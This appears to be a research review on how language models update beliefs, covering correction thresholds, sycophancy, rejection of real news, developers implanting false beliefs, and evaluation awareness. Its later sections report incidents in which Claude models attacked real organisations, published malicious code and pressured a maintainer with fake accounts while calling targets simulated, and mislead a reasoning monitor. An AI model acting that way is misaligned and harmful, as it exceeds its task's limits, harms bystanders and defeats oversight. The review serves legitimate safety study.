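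The 20% figure may understate what models could do with training. *Mechanisms of Introspective Awareness* describes work by Rivera and Africa, who fine-tuned models to detect injections with up to 95.5% accuracy. Their models named 71.2% of concepts they had not trained on and raised no false alarms. The paper also describes a less impressive explanation for such results, which Lederman and Mahowald investigated in open models. An injection can make the text in front of a model seem improbable, and the model may report an anomaly for that reason without observing its own state. The *Sleight of Word Benchmark (2026)* warns that models tend to answer yes when asked whether they detected tampering. It also describes detection rates as modest in studies where researchers altered a model's written reasoning.

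In these experiments, researchers altered activations or text while the model ran. *Latent Introspection (2026)* found that models can detect earlier injections. One of its prompts told the model that the experimenter was using fine-tuned weights, but this was deliberately false. A brief injection stands out against a model's normal activity, whereas fine-tuning changes the normal activity itself, and the model has no copy of its earlier self for comparison.

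### Describing a change in the weights

A model can describe changes to its weights if someone trains it to. In *Learning to Interpret Weight Differences in Language Models*, Goel, Kim and colleagues (2025) made thousands of fine-tuned copies of a model, each with one known change. They trained an adapter, a small set of extra weights that makes a copy answer a question about its own fine-tuning, and then attached it to copies with changes that were not in the adapter's training data.

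In the first test, each copy had learned to bring up a particular topic, such as American basketball, when a message began with a secret code. The researchers asked which topic the copy had trained on, without giving the code, and had another model score the answers from 1 to 5. On 100 new copies, the adapter averaged 4.76. Without it, a second model guessing the topic from the copy's answer averaged 1.21, and asking 20 ordinary questions raised this only to 1.38. The adapter still scored above 4.5 when the code was an invisible character, which had not appeared in its training.

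The second test was more like implanting a fact. Each copy learned from 100 stories about one invented event, such as a dragon boat race in Vancouver, but never saw the headline that summarised them. With an adapter trained for this task, the copies recovered the headlines better than the comparison methods did. In one of those methods, the copy wrote a news story and another model summarised it.

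A fine-tuned model therefore contains much more information about its training than it gives when asked directly. There is also some evidence that a model has an advantage in explaining itself. Li, Guo and colleagues (2025), in *Training Language Models to Explain Their Own Computations*, fine-tuned models to describe features and causes inside a network. Training a model to explain its own internals generally worked better than training a different model to explain them, even a much more capable one.

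Someone has to make the adapter, and so far it works only in narrow settings. An adapter trained to report hidden topics was useless for news headlines, and one trained on headlines was useless for hidden topics. Each copy of the model had also learned just one thing, while a commercial model's later training covers a great many. The adapter reports what the copy learned without indicating whether it is true, so it would describe a planted story about a boat race in the same way as a real one.

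### Dating a belief

Knowing when a model learned something could also help. If a developer last updated a model's knowledge of baking in March, a baking belief that seemed to date from June would deserve attention. In *Fresh in memory*, Krasheninnikov, Turner and Krueger (2025) fine-tuned a small Llama model on six sets of facts, one after another, about famous people whose names they had replaced with random strings. When they averaged the model's activations for each set, the six averages lay along a line in the order of training.

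Probes could tell names in the first set from names in the last about 90% of the time, though neighbouring sets were harder to distinguish. With extra training, the model itself could report with about 80% accuracy the stage at which it had learned a name. After 30 more training passes through all six sets mixed together, the probes were still right about 63% of the time, compared with 50% by chance. The model's confidence in its answers did not fully explain these results.

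However, the signal mainly reflects when the model last trained on something. When Krasheninnikov and colleagues retrained the model on an old set, that set moved to the recent end of the line. Retraining on a true fact would therefore make it look new. A falsehood from the original training data would look as old as the truths around it, so the signal would not help detect it.

Suppose an auditor examines 10,000 beliefs about food, ten of them recently implanted. A test that dates each belief correctly 90% of the time would flag about nine of the ten, along with 999 of the others. The auditor would then have roughly 1,000 beliefs to check against a cookbook instead of 10,000.

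## How many true corrections are lost when a model resists false ones

Suppose two customers write to a bakery's AI assistant about a cake recipe. One says the cake should bake at 450°F, which is false. The other says the recipe leaves out the eggs, which is true. Someone will end up with a bad cake if the assistant accepts the false correction or dismisses the true one.

An assistant that never changed its answers would get a perfect score on a test that counted only accepted falsehoods, but it would also keep its own mistakes when users corrected them. Lee (2026), in *Room to Reconsider*, found a model that behaved this way under some conditions. Lee asked small open models multiple-choice questions, then told them, "I don't think that's right. Are you sure?" When OLMo-2, a model with 7 billion parameters, had to give its final answer without writing anything first, it never abandoned a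 right answer or corrected a wrong one. When it could write a full reply first, it abandoned 19.7% of its right answers and corrected 33.7% of its wrong ones.

Many tests measure only resistance to false corrections. Xu and colleagues, for example, tried to mislead models only on questions they could already answer, and left out facts that change over time, such as who is prime minister, so that knowledge updating wouldn't confuse the results. That makes sense in a study of how firmly models hold what they know, but a model that rejected every correction would do as well on such a test as one that rejected only the false ones.

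### How sure a model needs to be

Let *p* be the probability that a claim is true, after the model has weighed its prior knowledge and the source. Let *B* be the gain from accepting the claim if it is true, and *L* the loss from accepting it if it is false, both compared with keeping the old belief. The expected gain from accepting is

*pB* − (1 − *p*)*L*

This is positive when

*p* > *L* / (*L* + *B*)

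If the loss is ten times the gain, the model should accept only when *p* is above 10/11, or about 0.91.

Suppose a clinic's assistant reads that the maximum dose of a medicine has doubled. If the claim is false, a patient could take an overdose. If it is true, a few patients would do slightly better on the higher dose. If the loss is ten times the gain, the assistant needs to be 91% sure of the claim before acting on it. Now suppose it reads that the clinic's office has moved. Believing a false move or ignoring a real one would send a visitor to the wrong building and waste about an hour, so the threshold is 50%. An assistant that is 80% sure of both claims should give out the new address and keep the old dose.

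But medical claims don't always need more evidence. Suppose the report is that the maximum dose has been halved because the medicine damages the liver, and suppose a low dose does little harm for a few weeks. Ignoring a true warning would then be much worse than believing a false one. If *B* is ten times *L*, the threshold falls to 1/11, or about 0.09. Making an assistant more resistant to every medical claim would make it slower to accept the warnings that matter most.

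### Training a model to do both

Stengel-Eskin, Hase and Bansal (2024), in *Teaching Models to Balance Resisting and Accepting Persuasion*, trained models against both errors at once. They had two small models discuss trivia questions. At each turn they generated several alternative replies, using prompts that told the model to argue from logic, emotion or credibility, or to be accepting or resistant. Each reply led to further replies, so one question produced a tree of possible conversations. They scored every reply by the rule

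score = (1 if its answer is correct, otherwise 0) + the scores of the replies that directly follow it

A reply that only says "I disagree" can therefore score well if it leads to correct answers later. The researchers then trained models to prefer the higher-scoring of two replies. One version of each model learned only from examples of resisting a wrong partner, and another learned from equal numbers of resisting and accepting examples.

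In the test, half of the conversations had a partner arguing against a right answer, and half had a partner correcting a wrong one.

| Model | Training | Right answer when the partner was wrong | Right answer when the partner was right |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral-7B | None | 25.3% | 65.6% |
| Mistral-7B | Resist only | 64.7% | 22.4% |
| Mistral-7B | Balanced | 53.0% | 59.2% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | None | 27.1% | 59.2% |
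| Llama-3.1-8B | Resist only | 54.7% | 19.4% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | Balanced | 61.7% | 60.2% |
| Llama-3.1-70B | None | 54.5% | 61.5% |
| Llama-3.1-70B | Resist only | 50.7% | 13.7% |
| Llama-3.1-70B | Balanced | 80.4% | 68.7% |

Models trained only to resist false corrections also lost most of the true ones. Balanced training made both Llama models better at resisting false corrections and accepting true ones. It made Mistral much better at resisting false corrections, but Mistral lost some true ones.

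The largest model's results also show that a score for resistance can be misleading. When the researchers asked the model whether it was sure, the untrained version's accuracy fell from 73.1% to 40.1%. The accuracy of the version trained only to resist barely changed, from 43.9% to 43.5%, but it was already low before the challenge. In some training runs, this version had learned to refuse to answer. The balanced version scored about 73% before and after the challenge.

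Whether a deployed model should accept corrections at all depends on how many of them are true. If a share *s* of the claims it meets are true, and it accepts a share *t* of the true ones and *f* of the false ones, its average gain per claim is

*stB* − (1 − *s*)*fL*

For the balanced 70-billion-parameter model, *t* is 0.687, and *f* is at most 0.196 if every wrong final answer counts as an accepted falsehood. If half the claims are true and *L* equals *B*, the model gains about 0.25*B* per claim. If *L* is instead ten times *B*, it loses about 0.64*B* per claim, so never updating would be better. If nine in ten claims are true, it gains about 0.42*B* per claim even when *L* is ten times *B*. The best model in the table could therefore be useful in an office but harmful on a forum full of planted claims about medicines, unless it adjusted its threshold.

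Stengel-Eskin and colleagues also used the probabilities that the balanced 8-billion-parameter model gave its own answer and its partner's to predict whether it would switch, and were right in about 96% of cases. The model had learned to adopt whichever answer seemed more plausible. This works well for trivia, where the right answer tends to be the more plausible one, but it would work badly for surprising news.

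### Whether fewer errors of one kind mean more of the other

A model can resist more false corrections without losing more true ones. *ClashEval* (2024) tested models with retrieved passages, some correct and some altered. When their own answer was wrong and the passage was correct, Claude Opus and GPT-4o each kept their answer only about 4% of the time. When their own answer was right and the passage was wrong, GPT-4o followed the passage in 61% of cases and Claude Opus in 31%.

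Results from 2026 are less encouraging. *Is Sycophancy a Form of In-Context Updating?* (Shapira, Cheng and Orgad, 2026) studied sycophancy, the tendency to agree with a user more than the evidence justifies. Each factual question came with a suggested answer, attributed either to the user or to a reliable source such as a textbook. Half of the suggestions corrected a wrong answer and half contradicted a right one. Claude Opus 5 adopted the user's suggestion 21% of the time, against 78% for Claude Sonnet 5, so it looks much less sycophantic. But Opus also adopted the reliable source's suggestion only 27% of the time, against 98% for Sonnet. Since half of the suggestions were wrong, Sonnet must have adopted nearly all of the reliable source's false ones too. Neither model's average shows that it can tell good suggestions from bad ones.

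Shapira and colleagues then tried system prompts that warned models against deferring to the user. The prompts didn't mention other sources, but the models became less willing to follow those too. Across the frontier models, the two declines correlated at 0.87. In two small open models, the researchers set 1,000 of the billions of weights to zero, selecting them using only cases where the model had given in to a user. This also made the models accept fewer true corrections from reliable sources, while their performance on unrelated tasks hardly changed. The same weights therefore seem to support both giving in to users and accepting true corrections.

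Training can have a similar effect. In *Sycophancy Suppression Can Impair Rational Updating*, Ma, Zou and colleagues (2026) trained four small models to keep right answers when a user disagreed without giving evidence, then tested whether they would still correct wrong answers after reading a reference note. On one set of fact-checking questions, Llama-3.1-8B gave in to unsupported pressure 32.9 percentage points less often, but it also corrected itself from the note 53.7 points less often. On questions about obscure subjects, the same training improved both behaviours. Training on both together prevented the loss on the fact-checking questions, but for Qwen3-8B it failed to improve both behaviours on three of the four datasets.

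What counts as a lost correction is open to dispute. *Sycophancy Mitigation Through Reinforcement Learning with Uncertainty-Aware Adaptive Reasoning Trajectories* (2025) tested models on 1,000 questions they had answered wrongly. A simulated user suggested the right answer but added, "I am not sure." Models fine-tuned against sycophancy accepted 27.4% to 46.7% of these corrections, while models trained with the paper's method, which rewards careful reasoning, accepted 64.8% to 79.6%. But a hesitant suggestion without evidence is weak support, and a model can't tell from it whether the user is right or just guessing. Shapira and colleagues argue that an update should be judged by the evidence available at the time, not by whether the new answer is correct. By that standard, the reference notes that Ma and colleagues used make a fairer test.

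The trade-off also depends on how much a model can write before it commits itself. If it answers a share *a* of questions correctly at first, drops a share *k* of its right answers when challenged and repairs a share *c* of its wrong ones, its accuracy changes by

(1 − *a*)*c* − *ak*

The challenge helps when *a* is below *c*/(*c* + *k*). In Lee's experiments, Qwen3-4B started with 66% of its answers right (*a*). With replies limited to 96 tokens, it dropped 8.4% of its right answers (*k*) and corrected 12.3% of its wrong ones (*c*). The break-even point was therefore 59%, and accuracy fell by about one percentage point, within the margin of error. With 1,024 tokens, it dropped 13.6% and corrected 43.2%. The break-even point rose to 76%, and accuracy rose by 5.7 percentage points.

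Lee also altered the model's activations to stop it from dropping right answers. When the model answered without reasoning, this cut dropped right answers from 6.1% to zero, but it also cut repairs of wrong ones from 13.8% to 1.5%. A developer may therefore do better to give a model more room to reason than to suppress its tendency to change its answers. The evidence comes from models of at most 8 billion parameters, and the challenge gave them no new information. They repaired their answers by reconsidering what they had learned in training, which wouldn't help with an event missing from their training data.

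### True news that models reject

On 3 January 2026, US forces captured the Venezuelan president, Nicolás Maduro. A few hours later, Wired asked several chatbots about the capture. ChatGPT answered, "That didn't happen," according to CJR's *AI Chatbots Can Search the Web—So Why Don't They?* (2026). Perplexity, an AI search service, suggested that reports of it probably came from misinformation or hypothetical scenarios.

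Showing a model evidence does not always get it to accept a true correction. In November 2025, the AI researcher Andrej Karpathy tried to convince Google's Gemini 3 that the year was 2025. BusinessGhana's *Gemini 3 refused to believe it was 2025 and hilarity ensued* reports that Karpathy showed it news articles, images and search results, and that the model called them AI-generated fakes.

In *One Fabrication Is Enough*, Zhang and Stadie (2026) measured the problem in newer models, using news from after the models' training cutoffs and invented articles. They showed the models one passage at a time, with the date, and asked whether it was fabricated.

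| Model | Real news it called fabricated | Invented news it called fabricated |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 68.1% | 100% |
| Gemini 3.7 Flash | 53.3% | 100% |
| GPT-5.6 | 41.7% | 100% |
| GLM-5.3 Flash | 19.9% | 91.8% |

On average, the models flagged 97.9% of the fabricated passages and 45.7% of the genuine ones. Suppose 10 out of 1,000 articles are fabricated. At these rates, a model would flag nearly all ten, along with about 452 genuine articles, so only about 2% of the flagged articles would be fabricated. An assistant that discarded every flagged article would lose nearly half of the genuine ones.

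The models could still tell the passages apart to some extent. When Zhang and Stadie told them that exactly one of five passages was fabricated, the models identified it 94% of the time. But they were bad at judging how suspicious to be.

The researchers also used the models' verdicts to filter news for a system that forecasts share prices. The filter removed 99.7% of the fabricated articles, 34% of the genuine passages and 47% of a separate set of genuine new articles. With no attack under way, it changed 27% of the system's decisions, compared with 18% when the researchers reran the system unfiltered. They found no measurable loss of accuracy, but such forecasts are too noisy to reveal a small one. The filter was also little help against subtler falsehoods. It removed 35% of genuine articles in which the researchers had changed one fact, about the same as the share of genuine passages it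 removed.

### Other options than accepting or rejecting

A model that is unsure can look the claim up. A perfect check would let it accept the claim only if it is true, for an expected gain of *pB*. Without a check, the most it can expect is the larger of zero and *pB* − (1 − *p*)*L*. The value of checking is the difference, which comes to

the smaller of *pB* and (1 − *p*)*L*

With *p* at 0.8, a check is worth 0.8*B* for the doubled dose, where *L* is 10*B*, and 0.2*B* for the new address, where *L* equals *B*. If a check takes more time or computing than it is worth, the assistant should decide without one.

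Looking things up works well for recent events. Suzgun, Shen and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating Commercial AI Chatbots as News Intermediaries*, asked six chatbots 2,100 multiple-choice questions about BBC stories from the same day. The best four answered more than 90% correctly. On questions about North American news, turning off web search lowered the chatbots' accuracy by between 31 and 46 percentage points.

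However, a model has to detect when it needs to search. CJR reports that ChatGPT answered the question about Maduro correctly two days after his capture, when it searched the web. Wired's *The US Invaded Venezuela and Captured Nicolás Maduro. ChatGPT Disagrees* reports that Claude first answered that the capture had not happened as of its training cutoff, then searched and corrected itself.

A search can also go wrong because the question contains a mistake. When Suzgun and colleagues changed one detail in questions about real events, four chatbots' accuracy fell from 88–96% to 19–70%. They suggest that chatbots take the user's version as fact and look for material that fits it. And a search can lead to the attacker's page. Zhang and Stadie rebuilt two forecasting systems that run many searches for each question, which found a planted article in about 90% of runs, compared with 17% for a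 system that searched once. To check a dose, an assistant should therefore go to a source the attacker is unlikely to control, such as the medicines regulator.

The assistant could instead ask the person for evidence. This suits claims that no public source covers, such as an office move. An honest person can often forward the landlord's letter, though a liar can forge one. If a change could do serious harm, the assistant should ask someone else, such as the clinic's pharmacist, to confirm it.

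A conditional answer gives both possibilities: "If the office has moved, go to Hill Street; the address on file is Mill Road." The reader can choose between them only after noticing the condition. In *Pushback in a Haystack* (2026), people read false statements followed by models' replies, which averaged about 47 lines, with only two or three lines of disagreement. English speakers' ratings marked the false statement as inaccurate 28.7% of the time after replies that disagreed indirectly, compared with 46.7% after explicit refutations. Among Chinese speakers, only replies that combined agreement with indirect disagreement reliably changed beliefs. For English speakers, at least, an assistant should state its doubt plainly and put it near the start.

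Finally, a model can use a claim for the present task without accepting it as true. The forum post *Gemini's Hypothetical Present* describes how, in February 2026, Gemini 3 Pro concluded in its reasoning that real news from its search results was "almost certainly simulated", then decided to answer as if the news described current reality. The author found that the model nearly always reached a reasonable answer, though it put a lot of effort into treating the world as hypothetical.

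Provisional acceptance lowers the threshold by limiting the damage. An assistant that uses a false address once misdirects one letter, but if it saves the address, it misdirects every later letter too. If using the claim only once cuts *L* from 10*B* to *B*, the threshold falls from 0.91 to 0.5. The software has to keep the claim out of the assistant's permanent notes, or at least keep it marked as unconfirmed. Provisional acceptance doesn't make the doubled dose safer, because taking it once may be enough to harm a patient.

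## Whether a model should believe what its developer tells it

A valid signature can prove that a message came from a model's developer, but the developer may still be mistaken or lying. Developers sometimes lie to their models, mostly to make them safer. A model therefore has to decide how far to trust its developer, even when it is certain that the developer sent the message.

### Why developers tell models false things

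A developer may want to know whether a model would sabotage the system due to replace it. Staging that situation for real could be dangerous, so the developer convinces the model that it is happening. Sutradhar and Roger list several uses for false beliefs: setting up honeypots (fake opportunities to misbehave), simulating conditions that don't exist yet, and replacing dangerous knowledge with plausible errors. A model that has learned a wrong method for making a toxin cannot reveal the right one, even if a user talks it out of refusing.

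Tests depend on concealment because a model that recognises a test may behave well only until it ends. The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced models, found that Claude Opus 4.6 identified tests 45.5% of the time when asked afterwards, compared with 12.5% for Opus 4.5. But Opus 4.6 mentioned being tested unprompted in only 2.3% of cases, compared with 11.0% for Opus 4.5. A developer who searched the models' reasoning for these mentions would have concluded that Opus 4.6 recognised tests less often.

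*A Model Organism for Studying Unverbalized Evaluation Awareness* (Donnelly, Chapple and colleagues, 2026) describes a model built to study how models recognize tests without saying so. The researchers trained Qwen3.5-27B on about 164,000 invented documents about a company whose models add the sign § to an answer whenever they think someone is testing them. Further training taught the model to use the sign without discussing tests in its reasoning. When the researchers added a sentence to the system prompt stating that the conversation was an evaluation, the share of answers with the sign rose from 5.0% to 94.3% on HarmBench, a set of harmful requests. On AgentHarm, where the model carries out tasks with tools, the share rose only from 0% to 6.3%. A plain statement about the model's situation seems to have had less influence in tasks with tools, though the sign may be a worse indicator there.

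A developer also can't easily check whether a deception has worked. Donnelly and colleagues used probes and two other kinds of tool to try to predict the sign from the model's activations, but none predicted it reliably.

Safety tests may not always need elaborate deception. Sutradhar and Roger tested a small model using their tag, which makes a model believe any text placed inside it. They found no benefit, because small models often acted as if they believed an ordinary honeypot prompt without the tag.

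### What a lie costs

Every deliberate lie makes a developer's honest statements weaker evidence. If a developer's yes-or-no claims are false one time in a hundred, each claim multiplies the odds that what it says is true by 99. If they are false one time in four, the multiplier is only 3, and the model has less reason to believe even a true correction about last week's election.

The damage can be smaller if the model knows what its developer lies about. A developer who lies only about whether a conversation is a test gives the model little reason to doubt an oven temperature. But the developer's assurance that a conversation is real can be evidence that it is a test. Suppose a developer includes the sentence "You are talking to a real customer" in 5% of real conversations and 50% of tests. If 1% of all conversations are tests, a model that has learned this pattern should raise its estimate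 of the chance that it is being tested from 1% to about 9% when it reads the sentence.

So far, models have shown little sign of reasoning this way about facts implanted in their weights. When Slocum and colleagues trained models on descriptions of the technique before using it on them, the models held the false beliefs just as firmly. A more capable model might connect such descriptions to its own beliefs, and its training data will probably include many published accounts of how developers deceive models.

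Falsehoods that replace dangerous knowledge can also mislead honest users. A doctor who asks how to treat someone exposed to a toxin needs some of the same chemistry as a poisoner. If the model believes the falsehood, it may confidently give the doctor wrong advice, whereas a refusal would at least prompt the doctor to look elsewhere.

A model that trusts its developer completely may make the opposite mistake of acting on a false statement even when the evidence in front of it shows the statement is wrong. Two sets of incidents in 2026 at first looked like examples of this.

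### Models told that they were in a simulation

In *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (September 2026), Anthropic examined four incidents in which Claude models broke into real organisations' systems during security exercises. The task was to find a hidden piece of data on a practice target. Each prompt described the exercise as having no internet access, but a configuration error had left the models connected, so an authorised source had unintentionally given them false information.

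In July, Anthropic explained the first three incidents largely as operational failures. The models had repeatedly called their surroundings a simulation, so they seemed to have attacked real targets by mistake. In September, Anthropic withdrew this explanation and said it should not have drawn such strong conclusions about what the models believed from their stated beliefs.

In the most serious case, Claude Mythos 5 published a malicious software package on a public site. Anthropic showed each piece of evidence from the incident separately to fresh copies of the model, which judged that 79% of the pieces came from real systems. During the incident, the model had clearly recognised only about 1% as signs of the real internet. It had attributed 72% to the simulation and ignored the question of whether the rest was real or simulated.

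Anthropic also paused the transcript at many points and asked the model whether its actions might affect real systems. Shortly after the model committed to its plan, about 88% of its answers acknowledged that they might. By the time it published the package, almost none did, although the evidence of this had grown stronger. The model admitted possible harm 27% of the time in a note described as private, compared with 13% otherwise.

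Stronger evidence that the system was real changed what the model wrote more than what it did. Anthropic added signs of this to replays that began just before the model committed to the plan. The model noted the possibility in 88% of replays, up from about 11%, but it went ahead about 45% of the time either way. Only an outright statement that the host was on the public internet made it avoid that route in every replay. Even then, it looked for a simulated way to do the same thing in 22% of those replays.

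By the behavioural definition of belief, Mythos 5 did not clearly believe that it was in a simulation, since its answers depended on how Anthropic asked and who would read them. It didn't clearly believe the opposite either, because it changed course when the evidence was conclusive. Anthropic looked for a hidden belief with a tool that translates activations into sentences. In 44 of the 234 actions where the model referred to a simulation, the tool produced descriptions of a real environment. Such tools can produce false descriptions, so Anthropic treats this as weak evidence.

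The other models had also been told that there was no internet access, but they came to different conclusions. The table covers the three incidents Anthropic studied in depth.

| Model | How it described the target | Effect of evidence that the target was real | What reliably stopped the attack in replays |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Mythos 5 | Part of a simulated internet | No clear change in its actions | An outright statement that the host was on the public internet |
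| Internal research model | Part of a sealed copy of the internet | It backed off in 5.5% of replays, and in none when the company looked fictitious | A sentence in its own reasoning that the situation was real |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | A real company, probably taking part in the exercise | No change in its actions | A note in the user's turn that access was prohibited |

Opus 4.7's behaviour is the clearest evidence that these models did not simply believe what they had been told. It recognised that it had reached a real company, despite being told otherwise in its prompt, but it was mistaken about having permission. In 75% of answers it said it was authorised to access the system, but when Anthropic asked who had authorised it, it always conceded that nobody had.

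These experiments cannot fully distinguish a false belief from recklessness. When Mythos 5 admitted some chance of real harm, such as 10%, Anthropic asked why it was continuing. In 56% of cases it went back to insisting that the environment was certainly simulated, and it stopped or limited its actions in only 7%. Even a sincere 90% belief that the environment was simulated would not have justified continuing. At that level of confidence, continuing makes sense only if the harm in a real environment would be less than nine times the benefit in a simulated one, and the benefit here was a point in an exercise.

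### When a model says a target is real and attacks anyway

UK AISI's *Investigating alignment failures in AISI’s incident* (2026) describes a separate incident at AISI in July 2026. Mythos 5 submitted malicious code to a software project maintained by a real person and created fake accounts to pressure that person into accepting it. AISI reports that no real-world harm resulted. According to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026), internet access was deliberate this time, and the model took unsanctioned actions in 9 of 43 runs. The model again described the people it was targeting as simulated, so this kind of reasoning can occur without an accidental connection to the internet.

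In *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's Behaviour*, Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026) tested whether better information would have prevented the attack. In long tasks, software periodically replaces the earlier conversation with a summary so that the model doesn't run out of context. The researchers took the summary from just before the attack and inserted up to 16 pieces of information indicating that the maintainer was a real person with no part in the exercise. They then let the model continue in a simulated environment or asked it directly about the maintainer.

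After about four additions, the model usually answered that an attack would be out of scope and would harm a real person. With all 16 additions, it still attacked in every sample. When the researchers also added a section telling it not to attack, it attacked in 3 of 25 samples. The prohibition had far more effect than information about who would get hurt, as it had with Opus 4.7.

The additions were in the model's summary of its own work, not in a new message from the developer, so we can learn little from the experiment about how much the model trusts its developer. Järviniemi and colleagues note that limits on a task would normally appear in the system prompt or a user's message. Anthropic tried putting them in a user's message with Mythos 5. When a reminder of the task's limits was the last thing in its context, the model stopped in 90% of replays. When three of its own turns followed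 the reminder, it stopped in only 40%, so an instruction that a model accepts can evidently lose much of its effect within a few steps.

Six of the seven models that Järviniemi and colleagues tested often attacked in situations where they said, when asked, that an attack would harm real people. This gap between answers and actions depended somewhat on the question. When the researchers asked only whether the maintainer was real, the gap was clear in just three models: Mythos 5, Opus 4.8 and Opus 5.

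Järviniemi and colleagues call Mythos 5's behaviour a form of motivated reasoning. For example, the model found a file of instructions for an AI coding assistant in the maintainer's project and concluded that the maintainer was an AI, though plenty of human programmers keep such files. The researchers identified 15 types of clearly invalid argument about whether the maintainer was real. All of them favoured the conclusion that the maintainer was simulated, which would have allowed the model to continue. Mythos 5 used these arguments more often than any other model tested, including less capable ones, so a lack of ability doesn't explain them well. The researchers suspect that training rewarded completing tasks too strongly, but they did not have the training records to check.

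Bad reasoning of this kind can mislead a monitor too. Anthropic found that a new monitor, which reads models' reasoning for signs of sabotage or recklessness, would have missed the Mythos 5 incident because the model's account led the monitor to conclude that the environment was simulated. A separate system that blocks dangerous actions as they happen reliably caught these behaviours.

Newer models behaved better in a larger set of 100 simulated exercises. Järviniemi and colleagues found that Mythos 5 tried to deliver malicious code to someone outside the exercise in 60% of runs, compared with 1% for Opus 5 and none for Opus 5.5. The newer Claude models also suspected much more often that their conduct was being tested, a possibility Mythos 5 raised in only 2% of runs. They may have behaved better because they had improved or because they recognised the test.

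GPT-6 Astra tried to deliver malicious code in 32% of runs and stated in 89% that its tools were returning fabricated results. It was right, since the environment was simulated. The researchers argue that the attacks still broke the limits of the task, though one could argue that attacking something the model correctly takes to be fake reveals nothing about how it would treat a real person. The researchers also point out that Mythos 5 had called real people simulated, so evaluators who excuse bad behaviour whenever a model mentions a simulation will miss some of the cases that matter.

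### Rules on claims to speak for the developer

The operator's note that stopped Opus 4.7 shows how useful an authoritative message can be. That usefulness also gives attackers a reason to imitate such messages, and the largest laboratories have written rules for messages that supposedly come from them.

Anthropic's constitution, published in January 2026, describes how Claude should think and behave. It tells Claude to assume by default that it is not talking to Anthropic and to be suspicious of unverified claims that a message comes from the company. It asks for less suspicion when a message only requests more caution than usual. This makes sense because wrongly rejecting such a request can do more harm than wrongly accepting it. If a model believes a false warning that its target is real, an exercise goes unfinished, but if it ignores a true warning, it could harm a stranger. An attacker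 could still exploit the rule to interrupt useful work.

Under OpenAI's Model Spec, a message's authority depends on the channel it comes through. In an example from the 2025 versions, a user claims to be an OpenAI engineer testing the model's safety and tells it to ignore its policies. The model should give this message the same authority as any other user's message, even if the claim is true, because genuine guidance from OpenAI normally comes through the Model Spec itself or a system message.

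Both rules deal mainly with impostors. Anthropic's constitution is fairly open about whether the real developer tells the truth. It says the company cares about being honest with Claude but has to weigh this against the need to test it in artificial situations. It also asks Claude to be especially careful about concluding that a situation is unreal, and to consider what would be at stake if it were real. Mythos 5 reasoned in the way this passage warns against.

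### Promises to tell the truth

A developer could keep the ability to deceive a model in tests and still give it some statements it can rely on. Finnveden (2025), in *Being honest with AIs*, proposes reserving a string of text for such statements. The developer would promise never to lie in a message that contains the string, and would teach its models about the promise. This could help if a developer wanted to offer a model something in return for admitting harmful aims, because the model would have little reason to accept an offer it didn't believe.

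The string would need protection against forgery, such as a signature. Giving the model good reason to believe the promise is harder. Most of what a model knows about its developer comes from training data that the developer selects, and a dishonest developer could include the same reassuring documents as an honest one. Outside auditors could check the messages and publish their findings, but the model would still need a way to know that the reports were genuine.

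A model's trust in a channel proves little about the channel. Sutradhar and Roger's model trusted their tag even though most of the claims in its training were false. A developer could use similar training to make a model trust an honesty string, which would work equally well whether or not the developer kept its word.

The promise that makes the honest channel useful would also rule out some tests, such as making a false offer there to see how a model responds. One lie in the channel could undo the effect of many true statements if later models learned of it. The developer would also have to avoid accidental falsehoods, such as telling a model that it had no internet access without checking.

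Some evidence suggests that models act on promises from the people running them. In replays of the internal research model's incident, Anthropic added an instruction that the model could use a certain command to end the task without penalty if a fault made it impossible. In every replay, the model then gave up within four turns of discovering that its target was down. In the original run, it had gone on to attack other organisations' systems. The replays don't show whether the model believed there would be no penalty or simply followed the new instruction.

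An offer of this kind also has to work. In the fourth incident, an early version of Claude Opus 4.6 accidentally made its own target unreachable and tried to end the task with a command, which failed because of another configuration error. The model tried seven more times, and between attempts it broke into a stranger's computer.
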